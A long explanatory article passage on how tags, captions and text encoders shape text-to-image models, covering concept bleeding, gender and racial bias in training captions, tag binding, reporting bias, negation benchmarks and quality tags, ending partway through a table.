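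Stable Diffusion 3 allows a closer comparison of CLIP and T5 because it uses both. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) found that words encoded by CLIP mostly influenced specific regions of the image, while words encoded by T5 had a wider influence, with "blue sky" also affecting the sea, for instance. That fits the developer's suspicion, though wider influence could also help a style apply to the whole picture.

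Other evidence shows that CLIP also mixes concepts together. *ASemConsist* (2025) examined the vectors for prompts that describe one character in several scenes, and found that both encoders mixed information about the character's identity with unrelated information. In NovelAI's early models, which used CLIP, the red of a requested dress spread to Hatsune Miku's hair. On the 300 prompts collected for *Dominant vs. Dominated*, one concept crowded out the other in 85% of cases with SDXL, which uses CLIP, and in 67% with PixArt, which uses T5. The researchers had chosen prompts that failed in an older CLIP model, which may have made SDXL look worse, but crowding out clearly happens with CLIP as well as T5.

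Anima uses neither encoder, and motimalu reports some "concept bleeding" in the Kirazuri version, especially when a prompt is short and contains only tags. So T5 may contribute to V7's locking, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. A better test would train one image network on the same captions with each encoder, then ask for familiar characters in styles they had never appeared in. Wang, Ge and colleagues used this kind of design to compare encoders, but they measured how well pictures matched their prompts overall.

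### Separate captions and synthetic variations

Pony V7's captions were already meant to separate content from style. One passage described who and what was in a picture, and another covered the lighting, medium, colors and shading without mentioning the subject. In the guide's example, the first passage describes the pony Pinkie Pie in a wedding dress, and the second describes a semi-realistic digital illustration with soft lighting from the top left. During training, the program sometimes used only one of the two passages, which in principle lets the network learn what each contributes.

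The separation wasn't complete. The type of shot, such as a close-up, appeared sometimes in the content passage and sometimes in the style passage. The captions were also nearly always long, and the guide says leaving out parts did little to change this because the remaining passages were still detailed. T5 needed so much memory that the developer had to encode the captions in advance, which limited how many versions of each the model could see. More fundamentally, separate captions don't create new combinations of content and style. If every picture of a character is a photograph, the model still has no example of that character in another style.

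Synthetic variations are meant to supply those examples. For V7.1, the developer planned to redraw existing pictures in many styles while keeping their content the same. The developer also planned longer training and more varied captions. The fine-tuning experiment in *Dominant vs. Dominated* gives the idea some support.

But Qu and Xie's results suggest that the benefit may be narrow. They fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with other objects pasted in, and the accuracy gap between usual and unusual pairs fell from 10 points to 1 on new pictures made the same way. On their fully generated pictures, this training helped barely more than training on unedited photographs. CLIP had apparently learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual pairs in general. A model trained on redrawn pictures could likewise learn the styles the developer chose and still lock when a user asks for another.

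Changing the model's attention during image generation has had less effect so far. *Dominant vs. Dominated* reports that strengthening the neglected word and weakening the dominant one during the early steps lowered the average dominance score only from 80 to 75. For Kirazuri, motimalu recommends longer lists of tags and detailed descriptions in sentences. These give the model more context, as "stethoscope" does for "doctor", but the user has to notice which unwanted trait a word adds.

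## How label habits produce gender bias

A word can add a gender that the prompt didn't specify, much as "polar bear" adds snow. If the prompt is just "a mechanic", the model still has to draw a particular person, and several things can make that person a man. Men may outnumber women among the mechanics in the training pictures. Captions may say "female mechanic" for women but just "mechanic" for men. The prompt may also be much less detailed than most captions, so the model relies on the training pictures whose captions were equally short on detail. The remedy depends on which of these is responsible. For example, adding pictures of female mechanics won't help much if their captions all say "female" and the prompt doesn't.

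### Girls and boys on Danbooru

Danbooru has far more pictures of female characters than of male ones. Hugging Face's *wd v1 4 moat tagger v2*, the label list for one of SmilingWolf's auto-taggers, covers about 5.9 million posts. The tag "1girl", for a picture with one girl in it, is on 4,225,150 of them (71%), while "1boy" is on 881,194 (15%). A picture of one girl and one boy has both tags, so fewer than 15% of the posts show a boy alone.

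Park and colleagues trace the imbalance to anime and manga, which feature female characters more prominently. They expected a model trained on such pictures to do worse with male characters, and they report "significant discrepancies" in Illustrious v0.1, with the failed "1boy, doctor" prompt as their example.

Nearly 900,000 pictures should be enough to learn what a boy looks like. If the logarithmic rule for web-trained models also applies here, having 4.8 times fewer pictures would lower the score by about 70% as much as a tenfold drop would. The shortage probably matters more for combinations of tags. Suppose a tag for an unusual weapon is on 1,000 pictures and boys appear in 15% of them. Only 150 pictures then show both a boy and the weapon, and in some of those a girl may be holding it.

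Park and colleagues say they later solved the problem by removing "unfocused annotations" from the dataset. They don't define the phrase, but it seems to mean tags that were too vague or didn't fit the main subject. If cleaning up the tags was enough, poor labeling must have caused part of the problem. But they give no before-and-after figures, and they also added computer-generated pictures, which may have helped.

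Danbooru's taggers normally state gender for both sexes, so a user can specify a character's gender with one tag. If the prompt omits that tag, a model that follows the proportions in its training pictures will usually draw a girl.

The site's other labels treat men and women less evenly. It has a "male focus" tag but no female counterpart, which makes pictures mainly about men the special case. Fanlore also reports that pin-up art of men tends to get lower scores, while pictures of scantily clad women get far more votes and favorites. Developers who turn those scores into quality words could pass the preference on to their models.

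### Why captions say "female mechanic"

Men outnumber women in web pictures, though by much less. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues examined the 376 million pictures they could still download from that dataset. A detection program drew a box around every person it found, and they kept the 200 million boxes large enough to classify. About 42% showed men and 35% women, and most of the rest were unclear.

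The classifier learned from a sample of pictures labeled by three vision-language models, mostly those on which all three agreed. It was right 97% of the time on held-out pictures from the same source, and 95% and 90% on two other collections. It judged people only by their appearance and had no category for non-binary people.

These totals don't show what a model will learn about mechanics. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined Stable Diffusion's training captions for 62 occupations. On average, 59.5% of the captions stated the person's gender. For mechanics, captions stated it for 68% of the women but only 30% of the men. Captions also tended to use female words more often in occupations with fewer women, with a correlation of −0.46.

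Suppose the training data has 1,000 pictures of mechanics, of which 100 show women and 900 show men, and captions state gender at the rates Seshadri and colleagues found.

| Pictures of mechanics | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption states gender | 68 | 270 | 20% |
| Caption doesn't state gender | 32 | 630 | 5% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A prompt for "a photo of a mechanic" most resembles the captions that don't state gender. A model that had learned these labels perfectly would therefore draw a woman 5% of the time, even though women make up 10% of the mechanics in its training data. This can happen even when every caption is accurate, because people mention what seems unusual, as the taggers did with overcast beaches.

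The same habit makes it easy to generate a picture of a woman by stating the gender in the prompt. When Seshadri and colleagues prompted the model with captions that stated gender, its images matched the gender in the training picture 98.41% of the time. "Female mechanic" works well because many captions use similar phrases.

### Measuring amplification

Researchers speak of bias amplification when a model's pictures are more lopsided than its training data. Seshadri and colleagues measured it for each occupation as

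A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. In their example, 25% of the engineers in the training pictures are women, but only 10% of those the model draws. The amplification is 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. Among engineers whose captions don't state gender, however, only 10% are women, so a comparison with those pictures gives an amplification of zero.

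They generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". From the training data, they sampled 500 captions that named the occupation. They then repeated the comparison with captions closer to the prompts. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over the occupations and prompts.

| Training captions | Prompts | Amplification (points) |
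|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | The four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | The four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompts | The four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Worded like the prompts, without gender words | The four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Random captions naming the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

To find captions worded like the prompts, the researchers used a language model that gives similar texts similar vectors. This also removed some differences in meaning between the captions and the generated images. Random captions with the word "president" included the heads of companies and sports organizations, but the image generator mostly drew national leaders. The captions closest to the prompt were mainly about US presidents.

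The result of 0.68 makes the model look slightly better than it is, because most captions state a gender and the model only has to follow the word. On captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, still 84% less than in the original comparison.

Wording therefore accounts for most of the apparent amplification, but the amount that remains depends heavily on the prompt. With matched captions and no gender words, the remaining amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" someone. The model generated mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". The averages also exclude occupations that switched from mostly one gender to mostly the other. An occupation that went from 55% women in the training data to 30% in the generated pictures would be left out, even though the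 share of women fell by 25 points.

Someone who types "a mechanic" still gets nearly all men, even if the gap can be explained. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use. In the example with 1,000 mechanics, deleting every gender word would raise the share of women for "mechanic" from 5% to 10%, but it would also strip the gender words from the 68 captions that teach the model what "female mechanic" means. A developer could avoid that loss by training on both versions of each caption.

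### How well the counts predict the pictures

Girrbach and colleagues compared many more words. They took lists of social categories, including jobs such as "sailor" and roles such as "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions, which left 2,261 words from the main list. For each word, they calculated the share of women among pictures that showed only women or only men. They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with phrases such as "A picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 pictures per word that each showed one person of clear gender.

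A straight line through the results explained 64% of the variation between words for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. This figure is known as R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² would be 1 if the training share for each word, such as "sailor", allowed perfect predictions, and 0 if it helped no more than guessing the average each time. For one CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which photographs of men and women the researchers used to test it.

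Fitting a curve instead of a straight line added only one to three percentage points to the share explained. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect links explain some of the rest. For example, a word might seldom appear with pictures of men but often share captions with "garage", which often appears with them. Some of the rest may also be due to a difference in datasets, since the counts came from LAION-400M and these versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B. The researchers expected the two collections to have similar proportions.

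Both studies found that the gender a model draws largely follows the pictures and captions it trained on. But a high R² doesn't rule out amplification. Suppose women appear in 40%, 45%, 55% and 60% of the training pictures for four words, and in 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of the generated ones. All four points lie on a straight line, so R² is 1, yet the average amplification is 22.5 percentage points.

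Girrbach and colleagues also counted every caption that contained a given word, including captions that stated gender, although their prompts didn't. Given what Seshadri and colleagues found, this mismatch could account for some of the unexplained variation. Repeating the analysis with only captions that don't state gender would show how much.

Neither study can separate the captions' effect from the text encoder's. Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder learned its own associations from data that OpenAI never released, and Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much the encoder contributed. A controlled test would train the same model several times, changing only the share of women in the pictures or only how often the captions mention gender.

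The same pattern appears in several generators. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) tested five models on prompts that included 1,405 everyday activities and found similar gender ratios in all of them. This could be because people caption images in similar ways across the web, or because the models share training data.

### What the rest of the prompt adds

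Prompt details that don't mention gender can still affect the gender of the person in the image. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) used a program to find wording that skews the results. In two of its examples, adding "pink", "child" or the activity of reading made the person more likely to be female, while the place had no such effect. Someone who adds detail to make a prompt less ambiguous may also make one gender more likely without realizing it.

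Stating the gender in a prompt can correct how many men and women appear, but not necessarily how they are portrayed. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked several generators for a man and a woman in the same job. Each model drew the requested gender, but the man did the work while the woman posed for the camera. Fair Diffusion, an earlier correction method, still left the woman posing or idle in every pair shown in the paper. A study that only counted men and women would miss this difference.

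Captions could contribute to this too. Seshadri and colleagues quote one that begins "Portrait of smiling young female mechanic", although it then describes her inspecting a car. If many captions that specify a woman also describe a smiling portrait, a model could learn to associate the word "female" with smiling portraits.

### Race in captions about crime

Girrbach and colleagues also looked at race. They searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and examined the people in the matching pictures. The share of people whom the classifier labeled Middle Eastern was 206% higher than in the dataset as a whole, or about three times as large. For Black people it was 51% higher, while for white and East Asian people it was 22% lower. Men's share was 57% higher.

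A caption describes the whole picture, so these figures don't show who the crime word referred to. Someone in a picture captioned "robbery" might be a suspect, a witness or a police officer. A model trained on that picture and its caption can still connect the word with everyone in it.

The researchers couldn't establish whether models inherit the pattern. Their attempt to predict racial bias from the counts was inconclusive because too few captions paired the tested words with people who weren't white. Racial labels are also less certain than gender labels. The classifier's agreement with human annotators was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but two humans agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.65.

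### Adapters and pictures on Civitai

Civitai, a website for sharing image models and the pictures people make with them, has a larger gender imbalance than Danbooru. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected records of more than 40 million pictures and over 230,000 models, nearly all of them adapters, from late 2022 to the end of 2024. They used a program to estimate the age and gender of people in a sample of 40,636 pictures. It detected 29,073 people, with 6.24 women for every man, and estimated an average age of about 24 for the women and about 31 for the men.

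About 85% of the pictures of women were rated above the all-ages level, compared with 74% of the pictures of men. Wagner and Cetinic warn that the true gap may be smaller because Civitai sets some of its ratings with automatic filters, which wrongly flag women more often than men. The age and gender program also recognizes only two genders, may make more mistakes with darker-skinned people, and may have counted some cartoon characters as people.

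These pictures show what users chose to make and share, which isn't the same as what a model produces when the prompt doesn't specify gender. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) analyzed Stable Diffusion prompts that people had typed on Discord and found significantly more for images of women than for images of men. "Beautiful" and "sexy" were typical of the prompts for women, and "masculine" and "bearded" of those for men.

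The tags creators put on their models show a similar difference. On Civitai, 29.2% of models had the tag "woman". Of these, 20.97% also had the tag "sexy", compared with 1.34% of those tagged "man". These tags advertise a model to other users and aren't part of its training text, so they are evidence of demand. Wagner and Cetinic suspect that popular tags also make a model easier to find, which would encourage other creators to use them.

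To see what the models produce without further instructions, the researchers gave the ten most popular full models the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", with the same settings and starting noise. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, on which most of the ten are based, also differed between the two prompts, but less. Additional training by the community therefore probably increased the difference, though two prompts can't show whether the new pictures or their labels were responsible.

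Many adapter files list the tags used in training and how often each occurred, which gives more direct evidence about labels. Wagner and Cetinic checked the 40,000 most downloaded models and could identify the labeling system for about 11,000. More than 70% of these matched Danbooru's vocabulary, and 14% matched CLIP Interrogator, a program that describes pictures in phrases. Among adapters that imitate real people, 42.6% included Danbooru tags, so creators had evidently labeled many photographs with a vocabulary developed for anime drawings.

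Wagner and Cetinic argue that auto-taggers carry the norms of a niche community into other models. Danbooru's vocabulary has many sexual terms and comparatively few for nature or art history, while CLIP Interrogator's has no explicit sexual terms. About half of the adapters with readable training text had at least one tag from Danbooru's sexual category.

That figure reflects the pictures as much as the labels, since an accurate auto-tagger should give explicit pictures explicit tags. Some creators may also have copied the tags from a booru or typed them by hand. To find out whether the auto-taggers tag women differently from men, someone would have to run them on photographs of men and women in similar clothes and poses and compare the tags.

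## What taggers and captioners leave out

Even when every tag on a picture is correct, the list may not show which tag belongs to which character. Take "2girls, red hair, blue hair, hat, sword". Suppose one girl has red hair and the other blue, and each item belongs to one of them. Four different pictures fit the list:

| Red-haired girl | Blue-haired girl |
|---|---|
| hat and sword | neither |
| hat | sword |
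| sword | hat |
| neither | hat and sword |

If the model is equally likely to produce each of the four ways to assign a hat and a sword to two girls, a user who wants the hat on the red-haired girl and the sword with the other will get that picture one time in four. With n characters and k items that could each belong to any character, there are nᵏ possible assignments, so three girls and five items give 3⁵ = 243.

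A sentence such as "a red-haired girl in a hat faces a blue-haired girl with a sword" fits only one of the four pictures. A tag list has no syntax to show which words go together. The fixed order used for Illustrious doesn't help, because it sorts tags by category and so groups both girls' clothes and hair together. Some Danbooru tags do contain a relation, such as "holding sign" or "sign around neck", but in a picture of two girls they don't show which girl has the sign. Taggers have little reason to record that, since anyone searching the archive can pick the right picture from the results.

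### Several characters in one picture

Park and colleagues had trouble controlling the positions and actions of several characters in Illustrious, and they blame the tags. Grouping related tags didn't solve the problem. Many pictures with several characters also had very few tags. They conclude that a model needs a description of each character, where each one is and how they relate. Later versions of Illustrious get some of this from longer machine-written captions.

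Famous characters are easier to keep apart than ones the user invents. In one of Park and colleagues' samples, the first version of Illustrious drew Otonose Kanade and Hatsune Miku side by side without mixing their features. The names probably help because the model has learned to associate each one with a particular set of hair, eyes and clothes. Someone who wants two invented characters has to list those traits separately, and the list doesn't indicate which character has which trait.

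Writing a sentence helps only if the text encoder captures its grammar. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed that CLIP and similar models often failed to do this. The models treated a caption much like an unordered collection of words, so it could match a picture about as well after some of its words were swapped. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggested that CLIP's training task was too easy. If only one picture in a batch shows a girl with a hat and a sword, the model can match it to its caption without encoding who has what. To fix this, they added captions that were wrong in such details to each batch.

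A later paper, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), attributes the weakness to how CLIP matches text with pictures, not to how it handles text alone. An image generator doesn't rely on that matching. It learns its own connection between the text vectors and pictures, so it may be able to use word order that CLIP's matching ignores. Most new general-purpose generators use language-model encoders, so this is mainly a problem for older designs, including the SDXL-based anime models. But no encoder can determine who is wearing the hat from training text that consists only of tags.

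### Why people don't mention what they see

Captions have grammar, but they still describe only part of what people see. This gap between what is in an image and what people mention is called reporting bias. It explains the missing "beach" tags on overcast pictures and the captions that specify "female mechanic" but not "male mechanic". In ordinary text, "people murder" is more common than "people breathe", because nobody needs to be told that people breathe.

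Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that reporting bias keeps information about position, number, absence and time out of captions. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the listener needs but no more.

Someone captioning a picture of a cat and a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog". "A cat left of a dog" would suggest that the position matters, and it doesn't specify whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's. People do mention position when one thing serves as a landmark for another, but usually in one direction, so "a poster above a bed" is more likely than "a bed under a poster".

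Counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats", and few readers need the number. People wouldn't write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog unless someone had a reason to expect parrots. Negative sentences also take people longer to process than positive ones. A caption for a picture of a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to add that the ball will fall afterwards, because that is too obvious to mention. The captioner often can't know what else happened before or after.

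In each case, the captioner leaves the information out because it doesn't serve the reader. A caption written for a different purpose would include different details. If someone had just adopted the cat, for example, the caption might well say where it was sitting.

### How rare these words are

To measure the gap, Kamath and colleagues searched four collections of training text for words such as "left of", "two", "not" and "before". They read 100 matches of each kind from each collection and estimated how many described something visible. "Jeans under $25", for instance, contains "under" but doesn't describe a position. The table gives their estimates as shares of all the texts.

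| Training text | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web alt text) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (partly written by GPT-4) | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo (detailed human descriptions and other datasets) | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The word "black" alone is in 3.2% of LAION's captions, far more than all the position words they searched for put together.

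These figures are rough, and the one for negation is probably too low. The search covered "not" and "n't" but left out "no" and "without", so it would have missed "a desk without a lamp". The search for position was also limited to "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of".

Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million, which would be plenty for learning a face or an art style. Relations seem to need more examples because they look different each time. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same color, so a model can use what it learns about "black" from one to draw the other, but a scene before a game and a scene before an exam have almost nothing visible in common. When a caption includes a relation, it usually names the main objects too, and CLIP can match the caption to its picture from the objects alone.

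### What more data and better instructions did

Kamath and colleagues then tested whether models had learned these skills. For each question, the model was given a picture and had to choose the right caption or, for some models, give a number. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, all from 2024 or earlier. People got essentially everything right.

| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
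|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| CLIP, large (ViT-H/14) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

CLIP did worse than chance on negation because it ignored the word "not". Suppose the picture shows a shiny red car and the choices include "a car that is not red", "a car that is not shiny" and the correct "a car that is not wooden". A model that skips "not" will pick "red" or "shiny" over "wooden", and so get the answer wrong. CLIP's score on negated attributes was almost exactly 100 minus its score on ordinary ones.

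To test whether scale would help, the researchers compared 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion pictures. More computing power brought no improvement on position or time and very little on negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such projections can fail at much larger scales, and the projections apply to CLIP's way of training. The newer models in the table did far better on position, though their developers had also changed the data and the training task.

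Captions from other languages didn't help much either. A CLIP model trained with translated captions scored lower than its English-only counterpart on everything except negation, where it gained four points. Kamath and colleagues infer that speakers of all languages omit the same things. The largest drop, from 43.4 to 23.3 in counting, may have another cause, since the counting questions came from LAION's English captions and could have favored the English-only model.

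Asking people for the missing information worked much better. The researchers gave paid annotators the same 100 photographs with one of four sets of instructions. Three sets were adapted from existing datasets, and the fourth asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
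| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (used for Molmo) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues' own | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The LLaVA and PixMo instructions asked for counts and positions, and annotators supplied more of both but still wrote almost nothing about time. When the researchers added a 50-word minimum to COCO's instructions, half of the 50 captions included a count, but none contained a negation or a reference to time. Most of the annotators' counts were of two things, partly because few of the photographs showed more than two of anything.

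How much such captions would improve a model is less certain. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to build a large dataset, so they continued training LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 existing examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4. Training on the same amount of ordinary data, 6.9% of which involved counting, raised it only to 50.7. The 3.7-point difference shows that the share of counting examples matters, but most of the gap to human performance remained. The counting examples were also questions and answers about pictures, not captions written to the new instructions.

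These models all interpret pictures, but models that generate pictures learn from the same kinds of captions. If people write "cats" for any number of cats, a generator has few examples from which to learn what "six cats" should look like.

Danbooru's taggers leave out different things than captioners do. They count characters with tags such as "2girls", because people search for them, and they record the angle of view with tags such as "from side". A model trained on millions of pictures with these tags can learn the difference between one girl and two. But a tag such as "sword" doesn't show how many swords are in the picture.

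### Asking for something to be absent

Danbooru users can exclude a tag from a search, so taggers seldom need to record what a picture lacks. A few absences are useful enough to have their own tags. "No humans" covers pictures such as landscapes and still lifes, "solo" means that nobody else is present, and "sleeveless" describes a garment by what is missing. A model can learn "no humans" as a single label, just as it learns "stained glass". This teaches it what pictures without people look like, but not how "no" changes the meaning of other words. If a user types "no sword", the model has trained on many pictures tagged "sword" but not on many tagged "no sword".

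Models trained on sentences have a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 captions contain the word "lamp", and 10 of them say "without a lamp". A model that draws a lamp whenever the word appears will be right 99% of the time, so training does little to teach it what "without" means.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong. It used 4,800 prompts in which the same requirement could appear in positive or negated form, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". A picture passed only if it also contained every object named, so a model couldn't succeed by leaving out the cup. The benchmark tested 11 openly available models or model versions, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four pictures for each prompt.

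When a prompt made a single requirement about color, the models succeeded 85.0% of the time if it asked for the color and 31.3% if it ruled the color out. The test used ten colors, so a model that ignored the color word and chose at random would avoid the forbidden color about 90% of the time. Some of the colors may have been the usual ones for their objects, but 31.3% is so low that naming a color must have made it more likely to appear. Elfatairy and colleagues suggest checking this directly by also testing a prompt that doesn't mention color.

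The drop was smaller for other requirements, at 17 points for materials, 15 for directions such as "above", and under 3 for "near" and "far from". Negated requirements about depth passed slightly more often than positive ones, but in more than half of those passes the scoring program couldn't determine which object was in front. In 41.5% of the failed requirements across the whole test, the picture showed what the prompt had ruled out.

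An encoder trained to understand negation made little difference. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 14.5% overall with its usual encoder and 14.9% with NegationCLIP, though the comparison is imperfect because the two runs used different guidance settings. Still, an encoder that distinguishes "red" from "not red" can't help much if the image network never learned to draw them differently.

A second benchmark includes commercial models. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, generated pictures from pairs of prompts, such as one with a lamp on a desk and one without. Three programs estimated how strongly the lamp appeared in each picture, and the score was the difference:

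sensitivity = presence with the positive prompt − presence with the negated prompt

A model that always drew the lamp when asked and never when told not to would score 1, and a model that ignored the negation would score 0. The three open models scored between 0.020 and 0.038. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored 0.090. On the same prompts as GPT-Image-1.5, the open models averaged 0.027.

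These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the programs often missed changes that people could see. Human annotators judged that the unwanted thing had gone, or nearly gone, in 8.2% of a sample of pairs, while the programs detected this in 1.0%. But the most direct evidence in the study is that the annotators still saw the unwanted thing in 87.3% of the negated pictures they checked, which came from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. Models hardly ever drew something only when told not to.

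The open models handled negation best when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "not clean", as one would expect if they learned from captions that describe what is there. A user can take advantage of this by asking for "a bare desk" rather than "a desk without a lamp".

A negative prompt spares the model from interpreting "without". The user types "lamp" in a separate field, so the model only needs to have learned what a lamp looks like. For a single unwanted object, this should work better than "without a lamp" on most open models, although neither benchmark compared the two methods on the same requests.

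A negative prompt is less precise when the unwanted thing belongs elsewhere in the picture. If a user wants a non-red cup on a red table, the negative prompt "red" also works against the table's color. A negative prompt also can't easily control who has the sword in the picture of the two girls. "Sword" would make a sword less likely for either girl, while "blue-haired girl with a sword" works only if the model can already connect the sword to the right girl.

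### Counts, relations and negation in the newest models

Image generators can now handle most of the simple requests they failed at a few years ago. GenEval, a test from 2023, checks for named objects, small numbers, colors and basic positions. According to *GenOlympiad*, the best score was 0.61 when the test came out and is now about 0.90. Some of the remaining failures are grading errors. *EPIC* (2026) presents a method for making pictures follow prompts more closely. In that paper, GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of the method's pictures that GenEval's program had marked wrong and judged 190 correct. Prompts such as "five cars on the street" therefore no longer distinguish the best models.

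Harder tests also need better graders, because models that judge pictures can have the same weaknesses as models that draw them. Elfatairy and colleagues asked eight vision-language models either "is the bench wooden?" or the equivalent negated question. All eight agreed less with people on the negated question, by up to 18.8 points on a 100-point scale.

*LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) avoided this by having people label every object in the pictures. A logic program then checked the labels against the prompt. The prompts described scenes of three to nine colored cubes, spheres and cylinders, and a picture had to contain the right number of objects and meet the stated condition. The table shows how often two recent commercial models succeeded. Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image is also known as Nano Banana Pro.

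| Condition | Gemini-3-Pro-Image | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
| About single objects, such as "no object is a sphere" | 91–98% | 72–75% |
| A count, such as "at least three red objects" | 87% | 58% |
| Two equal or unequal counts | 100% | 40% |
| A relation for every object, such as "every cube has a sphere behind it" | 67% | 20% |
| All single conditions | 85% | 58% |
| Three conditions at once | 48% | 20% |
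| Six conditions at once | 20% | 0% |

Gemini-3-Pro-Image handled conditions about single objects well, including prohibitions. This suggests negation is becoming easier for the strongest models, at least in scenes of plain shapes, although the scores combine positive and negative conditions. GPT-Image-2's main problem was counting. When Abraham and colleagues ignored the total number of objects, its success rate on single conditions rose from 58% to 83%, while Gemini-3-Pro-Image's rose only from 85% to 89%.

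The researchers ran GPT-Image-2 at a low-quality setting to save money, so it may do better in normal use. The results for three and six conditions come from only 25 prompts each. Still, scores fall steeply for both models, as Elfatairy and colleagues also found with open models. In their test, the best score was 76.3% on one positive requirement but 8.4% when a prompt combined two positive and two negated ones.

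Both commercial models also tended to draw something when the conditions contradicted one another, although the prompts told them to leave the scene empty when that happened. Gemini-3-Pro-Image left the scene empty for 23% of the impossible prompts, and GPT-Image-2 for at most 1%.

*GenOlympiad* includes a newer model, GPT-Image-2.5, and uses deliberately difficult prompts. A prompt about quantity may require 35 objects or an exact angle, and one about space may require three-point perspective. The strict scores below, out of 100, count a picture only if it meets every requirement.

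| Model | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 11.2 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8 | 26.7 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the quantity score rose to 24.3, but the spatial score fell to 12.5. A fuller description can evidently help with counting, but describing positions in more detail doesn't ensure that the image model will place objects there.

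GPT-6 Astra beat every image generator in the test at both by writing a program that drew the picture. A program can set the number of objects to 35 and give each one exact coordinates, so the result doesn't depend on how often captioners counted objects. Its pictures scored lower on aesthetics, averaging 4.61 out of 10 compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

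## Quality and rating tags

Danbooru's rules keep opinions out of the tags, so its taggers don't record how good a picture is. Yet sample prompts for Illustrious, NoobAI and Anima all include the word "masterpiece". Developers add quality tags like this to the training text themselves, based on users' votes on each picture or on a program that predicts how much people would like it. The model then learns "masterpiece" the same way it learns "stained glass", from whatever the pictures with that label have in common.

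Many characters, objects and actions have too few good pictures for developers to train on those alone, as AstraliteHeart explains in Civitai's *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*. If developers keep the weaker pictures and label them with quality tags, the model can learn a rare character from crude sketches and still draw her well when the prompt includes a high-quality tag.

Illustrious can also draw badly on request, for example by imitating a drawing made in Microsoft Paint. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) treats this ability as a clue to how developers prepared their data. FLUX.1, DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 all produced a low-resolution picture when asked for one, which suggests that their training data included poor pictures with labels. This is weak evidence of how the data was prepared, since ordinary web captions also contain words like "blurry".

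### From votes to words

According to *Image Generation*, an unofficial guide to NovelAI, the company sorted the training pictures for its first anime model by a quality score and gave each range of percentiles its own tag, from "masterpiece" down to "worst quality". Park and colleagues did the same for Illustrious, using Danbooru's scores:

| Tag | Position when sorted by score | Share of pictures |
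|---|---|---|
| worst quality | lowest 8% | 8% |
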